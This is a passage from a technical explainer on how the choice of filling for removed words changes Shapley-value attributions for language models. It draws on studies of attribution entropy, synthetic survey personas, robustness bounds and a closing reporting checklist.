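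Gao found that attributions were more spread out in more capable models. Entropy measures this spread: it is zero when one earlier number gets all the credit and rises as the credit is divided among more numbers. In one example calculation, average entropy was 0.796 nats for text-davinci-001, 0.967 for GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) and 1.133 for GPT-4, roughly equivalent to dividing the credit equally among 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 earlier numbers.

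The underscores could have produced this pattern. Suppose a calculation contains "23 − 20 = 3" and the model later writes the 3 again. A weak model can only copy the earlier 3. A stronger model also copies the earlier 3 when it is visible, but can work it out from 23 and 20 when underscores replace it. The score is 1 if the model can produce the 3 and 0 otherwise.

| Number | Credit in the weak model | Credit in the strong model |
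|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 23 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 20 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Entropy in nats | 0 | 0.87 |

The two models behave the same way on the complete text, but the stronger one has a much higher entropy because it can recover the missing number. This difference in entropy is larger than the difference of 0.34 between text-davinci-001 and GPT-4. If the filling were a wrong number that both models copied, both would need the original 3 to answer correctly, and both would have an entropy of zero.

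Another experiment in the same post suggests that stronger models do correct errors in their calculations more often. Gao changed one number in a chain of thought by up to 3, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. On problems the model had originally solved, GPT-4 still reached the correct answer 68 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 33 per cent. One reader proposed that the model may treat the wrong number as a typo. A wrong number is therefore not a neutral filling either, because a strong model may ignore it while a weak one copies it.

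Gao warned that underscores or incorrect numbers take the model out of distribution, so its behaviour may not be representative. Gao also noted that Shapley values need not match how information flows inside the model, and would have preferred a more rigorous analysis. Gao had to set negative values to zero to calculate entropy, although few occurred.

Another reader suggested replacing a number and all its later repetitions with a variable such as "X". The model could then no longer recover the number by copying a repetition, though it could still recalculate it. The text would also be more natural, since mathematical writing often contains variables. The link between capability and spread-out attributions remains a hypothesis without such a comparison and with only one example. The hypothesis also concerns models that are now several generations old.

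### Synthetic respondents with missing attributes

Suchecki and Florès (November 2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tried two ways of withholding information from a model and got nearly the same result. They built 14,000 synthetic survey respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey. Each prompt listed 31 attributes of one person, including country, age, income situation and 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as that person.

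Their main conclusion is that the listed attributes determine the models' answers far more than real people's. A regression on the 31 attributes predicted 19 per cent of the variance in the real answers, 70 per cent in Gemini's and 73 per cent in GPT-5-mini's. This comparison uses complete prompts, so it does not depend on any filling.

Suchecki and Florès also use Shapley values to divide the predictable variation in answers among the attributes. Personal values account for 70 per cent of it in GPT-5-mini's answers and 37 per cent in people's. For this analysis, the model answered each question once with the full list of attributes, and the researchers fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression that discourages large coefficients) to its answers. Here v(S) is the share of variance that the regression explains when it uses only the attributes in S. The researchers therefore left attributes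 out of the regression, not the prompt, and did not run the language model on coalitions.

These values therefore describe which attributes predict answers across thousands of personas. Caring for nature is assigned 69.8 per cent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about worry over climate change, not 69.8 per cent of any one answer. Correlated attributes can also stand in for a missing column, much as an infill model can restore a missing word. The prompts have no blanks, so the choice of filling cannot affect these Shapley values.

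In a separate experiment with GPT-5-mini and 1,000 of the personas, the language model did receive prompts with missing information. For each question, Suchecki and Florès withheld the three attributes with the largest Shapley values. In one condition they deleted the three rows from the prompt, and in the other they kept the row labels and replaced the values with "not recorded". The table gives averages over the 15 questions, with both variances relative to the variance of real people's answers.

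| Measure | Full list | Rows deleted | "Not recorded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance of the model's answers | 0.613 | 0.428 | 0.420 |
| Variance predicted by the available attributes | 0.427 | 0.230 | 0.219 |
| Share of the most common answer | 45.1% | 55.0% | 54.8% |
| Answers changed from the full list | – | 52.9% | 54.3% |

About 30 per cent of GPT-5-mini's answers differ when the same prompt is repeated, so not all the changed answers are due to the missing attributes. The predictable variance is a better measure of their effect. Deleting the attributes left 53.7 per cent of it, and replacing them with "not recorded" left 51.1 per cent. The difference of 2.6 percentage points has a 95 per cent interval from 0.5 to 4.6, so it is probably real, but it is small compared with the loss of nearly half under either filling. The choice of filling therefore does not change the conclusion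 that GPT-5-mini depends heavily on these attributes.

The result also holds for individual questions, and the two fillings agree even where withholding information has an unexpected effect. The predictable variance in life satisfaction fell to 9.8 per cent of its original level under deletion and to 12.0 per cent under "not recorded". For attitudes to immigrants of another ethnic group, it rose to 125.5 and 118.3 per cent, because the model's answers depended more on other attributes, such as openness to new experiences.

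Suchecki and Florès also argue that the model relies more on the remaining 28 attributes when the top three are missing. This secondary conclusion is more sensitive to the filling. With the full list in the prompt, those 28 alone predicted a variance of 0.184. This rose by 0.046 under deletion and by 0.035 under "not recorded", about a quarter less. The direction is the same under both, but anyone quoting the size of the effect should say which filling was used.

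This agreement is limited evidence about Shapley explanations, because every masked prompt still had 28 of its 31 attributes, whereas a Shapley calculation would also need prompts with only two or three. At that size, a long list of rows marked "not recorded" might affect the model quite differently from a very short list. The players were also whole rows, which are easier to remove cleanly than words in a sentence. A condition with three randomly chosen attributes missing would have shown how much of the loss comes from removing the top three in particular.

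Suchecki and Florès tested two ways of presenting missing information, and other fillings could give different results. Writing "somewhat like me" in all the withheld value rows would probably reduce the variance too, because every persona would get the same entry, but it could shift the average answer. A conditional filling would guess the missing values from the other 28 attributes, which would bring back some of the lost variation.

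### The lack of a large comparison on decoder models

There appears to be no large comparison of fillings in Shapley explanations of current decoder models (the left-to-right type behind chatbots). Mohammadi's check on Qwen comes closest, but it covers one model and sixteen versions of one question. It also leaves out ordinary reference texts and conditional filling, which Mohammadi describes as intractable in this setting. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a decoder model and a Shapley estimator, but varied the filling in the faithfulness test, not in the explanation.

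*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) provides related evidence for other attribution methods. It tests a family of methods on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by replacing words with zero embeddings, then repeats the test with padding tokens that the model can still read. With padding tokens, one of the proposed methods had the best or tied for best average in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama and Qwen, the ranking relative to the competing methods also stayed the same.

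This suggests that comparisons between attribution methods can hold when one fixed filling replaces another. It is weaker evidence about Shapley values, because only the test's filling changed. Zero embeddings and padding are also similar fillings, since both keep every position and put something unfamiliar in it. Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text token, although *Jacobian Scopes* notes that such tokens can attract a large share of the model's attention, which is a reason to avoid them.

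The amount of computation required is probably one reason why larger comparisons are missing. With 49 players and 1,000 random orders, Mohammadi's six alternative fillings on sixteen questions required about 4.7 million model runs. The same calculation for 1,000 questions would need almost 300 million. Dividing each prompt into fewer, larger players would make a larger comparison practical. With ten players per prompt, exact values would take 1,024 runs per filling, so comparing deletion, a marker and one reference text on 500 prompts would take about 1.5 million runs, a third of Mohammadi's total.

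## Deciding which conclusions survive a change of filling

Until someone runs such a comparison, analysts have to check for themselves whether a conclusion depends on the filling. They cannot show that a word's Shapley value is non-zero under every filling, because the reference text could be the input itself. Filling the gaps would then restore the original text, so v(S) would equal f(x) for every coalition S and every word would get a Shapley value of zero.

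Nobody would choose that reference in practice, but because it is possible, a conclusion can only survive over a stated set of fillings, and the analyst has to defend the set. In the "not bad" example, "not" has a positive value under deletion (+0.25) and under the infill (+0.10), which puts "not" in front of "bad" one time in three. If an infill model does this with probability p and splits the rest evenly between "very" and "so", the value of "not" is 0.2 − 0.3p, which is negative when p exceeds two-thirds. The sign of "not" therefore stays positive under both fillings in the example, but not under every infill model.

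### From a few fillings to their mixtures

A result that several fillings share also holds for fillings that the analyst never ran. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the Shapley values as φ = Av, where v lists the scores of all 2ⁿ coalitions and A is a table of weights. The filling changes v but never A. Suppose a mixture uses filling k with probability λ_k and averages the scores. Its Shapley values are

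$$\phi_i\Bigl(\sum_k\lambda_k v_k\Bigr)=\sum_k\lambda_k\,\phi_i(v_k)$$

If a word's Shapley value has the same sign under every filling, it keeps that sign under any mixture of them, because its value under a mixture is a weighted average of its values under the individual fillings. Likewise, if one word has a higher value than another under every filling, it also does under any mixture, because the difference between their values averages in the same way.

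If a mixture uses the infill with probability λ and deletion otherwise, "not" gets a Shapley value of 0.25 − 0.15λ and "bad" gets −0.05 + 0.15λ. The value for "not" is positive for every λ, so its sign survives the change of filling. The value for "bad" changes sign at λ = 1/3, and the lead of "not" over "bad" shrinks to a tie at λ = 1, so neither the sign of "bad" nor the ranking survives.

These mixtures use one filling for the whole text. Choosing a filling separately for each gap can produce texts that no mixture contains, like "New Angeles" in the earlier example. A word's contribution could have the same sign under two references but the opposite sign in such a text.

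Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, study records with yes-or-no inputs, where each absent input is replaced by "yes" with its own probability, independently of the others. The analyst knows each probability only to within an interval. Because the Shapley value is linear in each probability separately, its largest and smallest values occur where every probability is at one end of its interval. The analyst can therefore find the Shapley value's full range by checking only the combinations of endpoints.

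One of their classifiers accepts a record if at most one of its three inputs, x, y and z, is 1. For the record with three zeros, suppose the replacements for x and y are 1 half the time. If the replacement for z is 1 three-quarters of the time, z has a Shapley value of 0.25 and the other two have 0.19 each. If it is 1 only a quarter of the time, z has about 0.08 and the others 0.15 each. All the values stay positive, but z's goes from the largest to the smallest.

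The number of corners doubles with each added input. A twenty-word text with two candidate words for each gap has about a million corners, and each needs its own Shapley calculation. A general shortcut is unlikely, because Cifuentes and colleagues prove that even for decision trees it is NP-hard to decide whether a value can change sign. Deciding whether one input always ranks at least as high as another is similarly hard. For text, we can realistically claim only that a conclusion holds for a short list of fillings and their mixtures.

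### How far a value can move

Suppose switching from one filling to another changes the score of any coalition by at most e. Each marginal contribution is a difference between two scores, so it changes by at most 2e. The Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so it also changes by at most 2e.

One might expect the gap between two words to change by up to 4e, but the limit is again 2e. Subtracting one Shapley formula from the other gives

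$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

The weights add up to 1, and each bracket contains two scores that can each move by up to e. The full text has no gaps to fill, so the total to be divided, f(x) − v(∅), changes only through v(∅) and moves by at most e.

A value larger than 2e keeps its sign, and two values that differ by more than 2e keep their order. In the "not bad" example, the fillings differ most for "bad" alone, 0.1 against 0.3, so e is 0.2 and the limit is 0.4. The value for "not" starts at only 0.25, so this limit is too loose to guarantee anything, although each value actually changes by only 0.15.

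The limit is tighter when the fillings agree on both the full text and the empty text. Both fillings give the full text the same score, and here they also agree on the empty text. Each word makes 1/n of its contributions when it arrives first and 1/n when it arrives last, and these contributions can now change by at most e. The limit becomes 2e(1 − 1/n), which is 0.2 for two words, small enough to guarantee the sign of the Shapley value for "not". For a twenty-word text, the limit falls by only 5 per cent.

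Lin and colleagues bound the change in all the values together, showing that its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is at most 2e√n. This agrees with the limit for single words, because n changes of 2e have exactly that length. Their main theorems cover changes to the input or the model, but this step applies to any two lists of coalition scores, including those from two fillings. They describe their final bounds as overly conservative in many cases.

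They also give a second limit, √(2/n) times the Euclidean length of the change in all the scores. For "not bad" this is 0.22, close to the actual change of 0.21, while the first limit is 0.57. In longer texts the second limit is usually too loose to be useful. If the fillings' scores differ by 0.01 on every coalition of twenty words, it allows an overall change of 3.2, compared with 0.09 for the first.

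Measuring e over a million coalitions is impractical, and the differences in a sample may all be well below the largest. The limits are therefore most useful for showing when a conclusion is not guaranteed. If two fillings differ by 0.3 on one sampled coalition, the general 2e limit is at least 0.6, which is too wide to guarantee that a value of 0.2 stays positive. To find how far the values move, the analyst can subtract one filling's score from the other's for each coalition and compute the Shapley values of the differences.

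### Words with a guaranteed sign or a guaranteed zero

Some words' Shapley values keep their sign even when a change of filling alters their size. Suppose a word gives the text a higher score than any replacement would, whatever the other words are. Under a reference filling, each marginal contribution compares two texts that are identical except at that word's position, so none can be negative. Chen and Guo prove that the word's Shapley value is then at least zero. Random-sample values are averages of reference values, so they are also at least zero.

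If the model's output never depends on which word is at a position, every contribution from that position is guaranteed to be zero. Sundararajan and Najmi note that averaging over references preserves this guarantee.

Replacing removed tokens with a marker such as [MASK] works like using a reference text made of markers, but the conditions must then include the marker among the possible replacements. This is because a model could treat "the" and "a" alike and still change its output when it sees [MASK].

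Conditional filling can break both guarantees because keeping a word also changes what fills the other gaps. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with the model f = 100x + y and three equally likely records, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the output, but y's attribution is −7.9 in the record (1, 1) and +16.1 in (1, 0). If y is 0, x must be 1, which raises the expected output by far more than the lower y reduces it.

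Something similar could happen to "redeeming" in a film review. Even if the word always raises a classifier's score, an infill model given the word may write "its only redeeming feature" and fill the rest of the review with complaints. The average score would then fall, and the explanation would attribute the drop to "redeeming".

Deletion also breaks the guarantees by moving the other words. For example, a model might use only the second word of a text and output 1 if that word is "dazzles" and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for "The plot dazzles", but deleting "The" moves "dazzles" into second place and raises the output to 1. Deletion gives "The" a Shapley value of −1/6 although the model never uses the first word, whereas any reference filling gives it zero.

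A model may also give a higher score with a word than with any replacement, but a still higher score when the word is removed. For example, it may score a loan application higher with "Missed payments: 0" than with any other number, but higher still if the application doesn't mention missed payments.

The condition for a guaranteed sign is also hard to meet in ordinary language. "Strong" does not raise the sentiment of every sentence, since it can describe losses as well as earnings. With two players, however, an analyst can check directly whether the effect has the same direction in every coalition. Chen and Guo do this for "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace", which the general-purpose classifier BART-Large-MNLI assigns to an industry.

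| Words present | Probability of technology | Probability of finance |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| "AI" | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| "lending" | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| both | 0.56 | 0.33 |

"AI" raises the technology probability by 0.58 without "lending" and by 0.51 with it, so its Shapley value is 0.55. "Lending" lowers that probability with or without "AI". The signs of these effects therefore do not depend on how the formula weights the coalitions. Chen and Guo use an empty string as the baseline for both words, which amounts to deletion, so a different filling could still change the signs.

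### What each kind of conclusion needs

Conclusions differ in how much has to stay the same. The table runs roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| Conclusion | What must hold under every filling | Does it extend to mixtures? |
|---|---|---|
| The word raised the score | Its value stays above zero | Yes |
| The word has the highest value | It stays ahead of every other word | Yes |
| The full ranking | Every pair of neighbours keeps its order | Yes |
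| The size of a value | The value stays within a stated range | Yes |
| A group's share of credit, ignoring signs | The share stays within a stated range | No |
| One model relies on a word more than another does | The difference between the models keeps its sign | Yes, if both use the same mixture |

The order is only a guide, because much depends on the size of the values. For example, the top word may be easier to establish than the sign of a word near zero. "Top" should mean the highest signed value, because a word that gets +1 under one filling and −1 under another has a large effect under both but gets zero in an equal mixture.

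A full ranking of 49 words survives only if all 48 gaps between neighbouring words keep their signs, and some of those gaps will probably be tiny. Cifuentes and colleagues tested how easily rankings change, using a decision tree trained on Californian housing data with eight yes-or-no inputs. They estimated the replacement probabilities from five samples of the data and checked every corner of the resulting region for 20 records. For 10 of those records, the full ranking still depended on the probabilities when each sample held 12.8 per cent of the data. The top three depended on them for only 4 records, even with smaller samples of 6.4 per cent.

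Checking only a few corners can miss a reversal. For one record, closeness to the ocean ranked above income at 252 of the 256 corners. An analyst who tried ten corners at random would have missed the reversal about 85 per cent of the time. It would be wrong to say that closeness to the ocean "always ranks first", even if such a rare reversal hardly matters.

The sizes of Shapley values can easily change with the filling even when their ranking does not. Suppose a random-sample filling uses the input itself as the reference with probability λ. Every value is then multiplied by 1 − λ, while the signs, the ranking and the shares of credit stay the same. A statement such as "this word added 0.2" therefore needs to specify the filling.

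Shares of credit ignore signs, so a share under a mixture of fillings can fall outside the range of shares under the individual fillings. Suppose a price gets +1 under one filling and −1 under another, while an instruction gets +1 under both. The price has half the credit under each filling, but in an equal mixture its values cancel and its share is zero. Mohammadi's finding that prices and times get less than half of the credit held under all seven fillings on Qwen, but linearity does not guarantee that it holds under their mixtures.

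### Comparing two models

Two models may react differently to the same filling, so using it for both does not make the comparison fair. The diffusion model of Madsen and colleagues, for example, has a trained mask state, which ordinary left-to-right models lack. In an invented example of the effect on Shapley values, both models give "great film" a positive score of 0.9 and the fully masked text 0.5.

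| Words kept | Model trained with masks | Model that finds masks confusing |
|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| "film" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Shapley value of "great"** | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| **Shapley value of "film"** | 0.025 | 0.150 |

The two models differ only in how they score "great" beside a mask, yet the second appears to rely on "film" six times as much as the first. A comparison text made of ordinary words would be fairer, since both models learned from such words. However, mixtures of two texts can also affect models differently.

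The values can also differ because their totals differ. Chen and Guo compare two statements about stable earnings, one for Amazon and one for Coca-Cola, and treat the classifier with each company's name as a separate model. "Stable" and "earnings" get 0.38 and 0.36 for Amazon, and 0.52 and 0.61 for Coca-Cola. These values sum to the complete statement's score minus the baseline score. The complete statements score 0.61 and 0.91, so the baselines must score about −0.13 and −0.22. The totals differ by 0.39, of which 0.09 comes from the baselines. Reporting the baseline score, v(∅), for both models shows this contribution.

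Chen and Guo prove that if replacing the reference word with a given word always helps one model at least as much as another, that word's value is at least as high in the first model. They find no similar rule for different words in different models. Comparing "gross margin" for Tesla with "earnings" for Amazon is therefore unsafe even when the filling is the same.

Two fillings can also lead to different conclusions about a pair of models because they measure different things. Lin and colleagues prove that models with the same output on every realistic input always get the same values under conditional filling. Reference and random-sample filling do not guarantee this. A developer checking whether an update changed the model's behaviour on normal texts might therefore prefer conditional filling, but one looking for hidden dependence on a word also needs reference or random-sample values.

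Retraining can reverse the order of two closely correlated inputs even if the filling stays the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such inputs can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining, and put every input in order. In their survey, 68 per cent of 77 public datasets showed unstable explanations. This instability does not affect an explanation of one fixed model, but a claim about a type of model or a training method needs several training runs.

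### Step 1: fix the question and the fillings

Shapley values may not be the right tool for the question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for flexible models such as neural networks, methods like SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They recommend defining the task first, because running the model repeatedly may then work better. For example, someone who wants to know whether rewording an instruction will change an answer can reword it and run the model. A Shapley value does not predict the effect of such an edit, even when different fillings agree on the value.

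If a Shapley value does fit the question, the analyst should write down what it explains. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, lists five things to specify: the score, what stays fixed, the output, the process that generates it, and which parts of the input can receive credit. It is easy to overlook which parts can receive credit when explaining generated text, because the model's input also includes the words it has already written. Nguyen explained answers to 120 questions with Integrated Gradients and let all the text receive credit. The model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of the credit and the question received 25 per cent. This does not show that the question hardly mattered to the answer as a whole.

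Nguyen's list does not include the filling, so the analyst has to add it. Choosing two fillings for each question helps, since fillings that address the same question should give similar results.

| Question | Fillings that should roughly agree |
|---|---|
| What if the writer had left this out? | Deletion and attention blocking |
| What if this information were withheld? | "[REDACTED]" and "not recorded" |
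| How does this text differ from typical ones? | Random samples from two halves of a dataset |
| What does this word reveal, given the others? | Completions from two infill models |

Statisticians use a similar approach called multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis under every defensible combination of choices. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) reviews its risks. Too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect, and researchers can run many versions and report only the one they like. The analyst should therefore choose the fillings before seeing any Shapley values. Checks on v(∅) and on irrelevant sentences can still exclude a filling at this stage, as long as the analyst reports the exclusion.

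### Step 2: use the same coalitions for every filling

Using the same random orders for both fillings removes much of the sampling noise from the comparison. In the "not bad" example, suppose an analyst draws only one order for each filling and subtracts the value of "bad" under deletion from its value under the infill. The true difference is +0.15.

| Order under deletion | Order under the infill | Estimated difference |
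|---|---|---|
| "bad" first | "bad" first | +0.2 |
| "not" first | "not" first | +0.1 |
| "bad" first | "not" first | +0.8 |
| "not" first | "bad" first | −0.5 |

When the orders match, the estimate is always close to the true difference and has the right sign, but when they are independent, it can be far too large or negative.

If a word's contributions have standard deviation σ under both fillings and correlation ρ between them, using the same orders for both gives a difference with variance 2σ²(1 − ρ) per order. At a correlation of 0.8, this is as precise as using five times as many independent orders. The correlation may be low if the fillings produce very different texts. Matching the orders then helps less, but it still requires no extra computation.

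Two random-sample fillings can share their replacement words only if they use the same dataset, so comparing two datasets takes more orders.

### Step 3: measure the noise

The analyst can split the orders into, say, ten batches and compute every value in each. The spread between batches gives a margin of error for each value, for the gap between two words' values, and for the difference between two fillings. With 49 words, about two or three of the 95 per cent intervals will miss the true value by chance, so one surprising sign change among many words is weak evidence.

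When a model's outputs are random, storing one result per coalition ensures that the Shapley values add up, but Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look less random than it is. Repeated sampling reduces the noise, but the values still don't add up if each use of a coalition gets a new draw. An analyst can avoid both problems by storing results within a batch and starting each batch with an empty store. The values then add up in every batch, and the spread between batches includes the randomness of the answers.

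Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next token, removes most of this randomness. But it also changes what the explanation describes, so if users see sampled answers, the average over samples is the more relevant score.

Repeated draws are worth much more for some coalitions than for others. Suppose an exact calculation uses one stored result per coalition, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The variance of a word's Shapley value is

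$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi_i)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}^{-1}$$

With ten players, this gives a standard deviation of 0.22σ. About 86 per cent of the variance comes from four coalitions: the empty one, the full one, the word alone, and everything except the word. Across all ten players, these make up only 22 of the 1,024 coalitions. Drawing each of the 22 ten times takes 198 extra calls and lowers the standard deviation to 0.10σ. Drawing every coalition twice takes 1,024 extra calls and lowers it only to 0.15σ. If fragments produce more variable answers than nearly complete prompts do, the best way to divide the calls will be different.

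Within a batch, all the fillings should share the same stored result for the full text. Otherwise, random variation in the model's answers to the same prompt will look like an effect of the filling.

Faster estimators still need these checks. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) trains a model to predict the Shapley values of text classifiers without further runs of the classifier. A trained predictor can give the same values every time, but the values it learned from depend on the filling used to compute them. Its consistency across runs therefore does not show that the values would stay the same under a different filling.

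### Step 4: label each conclusion and report it

Each conclusion can then get one of three labels:

- **Stable:** it holds under every filling in the set, by more than the noise.
- **Specific to one question:** fillings that ask the same question agree, but fillings that ask different questions do not.
- **Artefact:** fillings that should agree do not, or the result appears only under a filling that fails the checks for distortion.

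If there is too much noise to choose a label, the analyst needs more runs. Two halves of a dataset may also disagree only because the samples are too small.

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a baseline is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one. This is right for conclusions specific to one question, but it seems too generous for artefacts. If a word supports an answer when the marker is "[REDACTED]" and opposes it when the marker is "not recorded", naming the marker does not make either sign informative.

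In the "not bad" example, "not" has a positive sign under both fillings. The negative sign of "bad" is harder to classify. It may correctly describe how the model handles "bad" in a review written without "not", or it may result from giving the model a one-word text. A second filling for the same question, such as attention blocking, would help to decide, though it also leaves "bad" on its own. Rewriting the review by hand without "not" would be a better check.

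Along with the ranges, the analyst should report whether the order of important words changed. In the housing data, the range for a property's age overlapped with the ranges for three other inputs, but age never ranked below any of them. Ranges can overlap without the order changing when the values rise and fall together.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for all kinds of feature attribution. It asks for the baseline and the value function, but not for results under a second filling. For Shapley explanations of text, a shorter list covers the main points:

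- **Target:** the model and version, the complete prompt, and the exact score and its scale.
- **Players:** the parts that can receive credit and the text that stays fixed, including any words the model wrote itself.
- **Fillings:** the exact marker, reference text, dataset or infill model, with a few filled texts as examples.
- **Excluded fillings:** any that the analyst tried and dropped, and why.
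- **End points:** the score of the full text, and v(∅) under each filling.
- **Computation:** the number of orders and draws, the random seeds, the temperature, and whether the software stored results.
- **Results:** each important value under every filling, with its margin of error.
- **Test:** a faithfulness test with at least one filling that played no part in the explanation.
- **Conclusions:** a label for each one and the set of fillings it covers.
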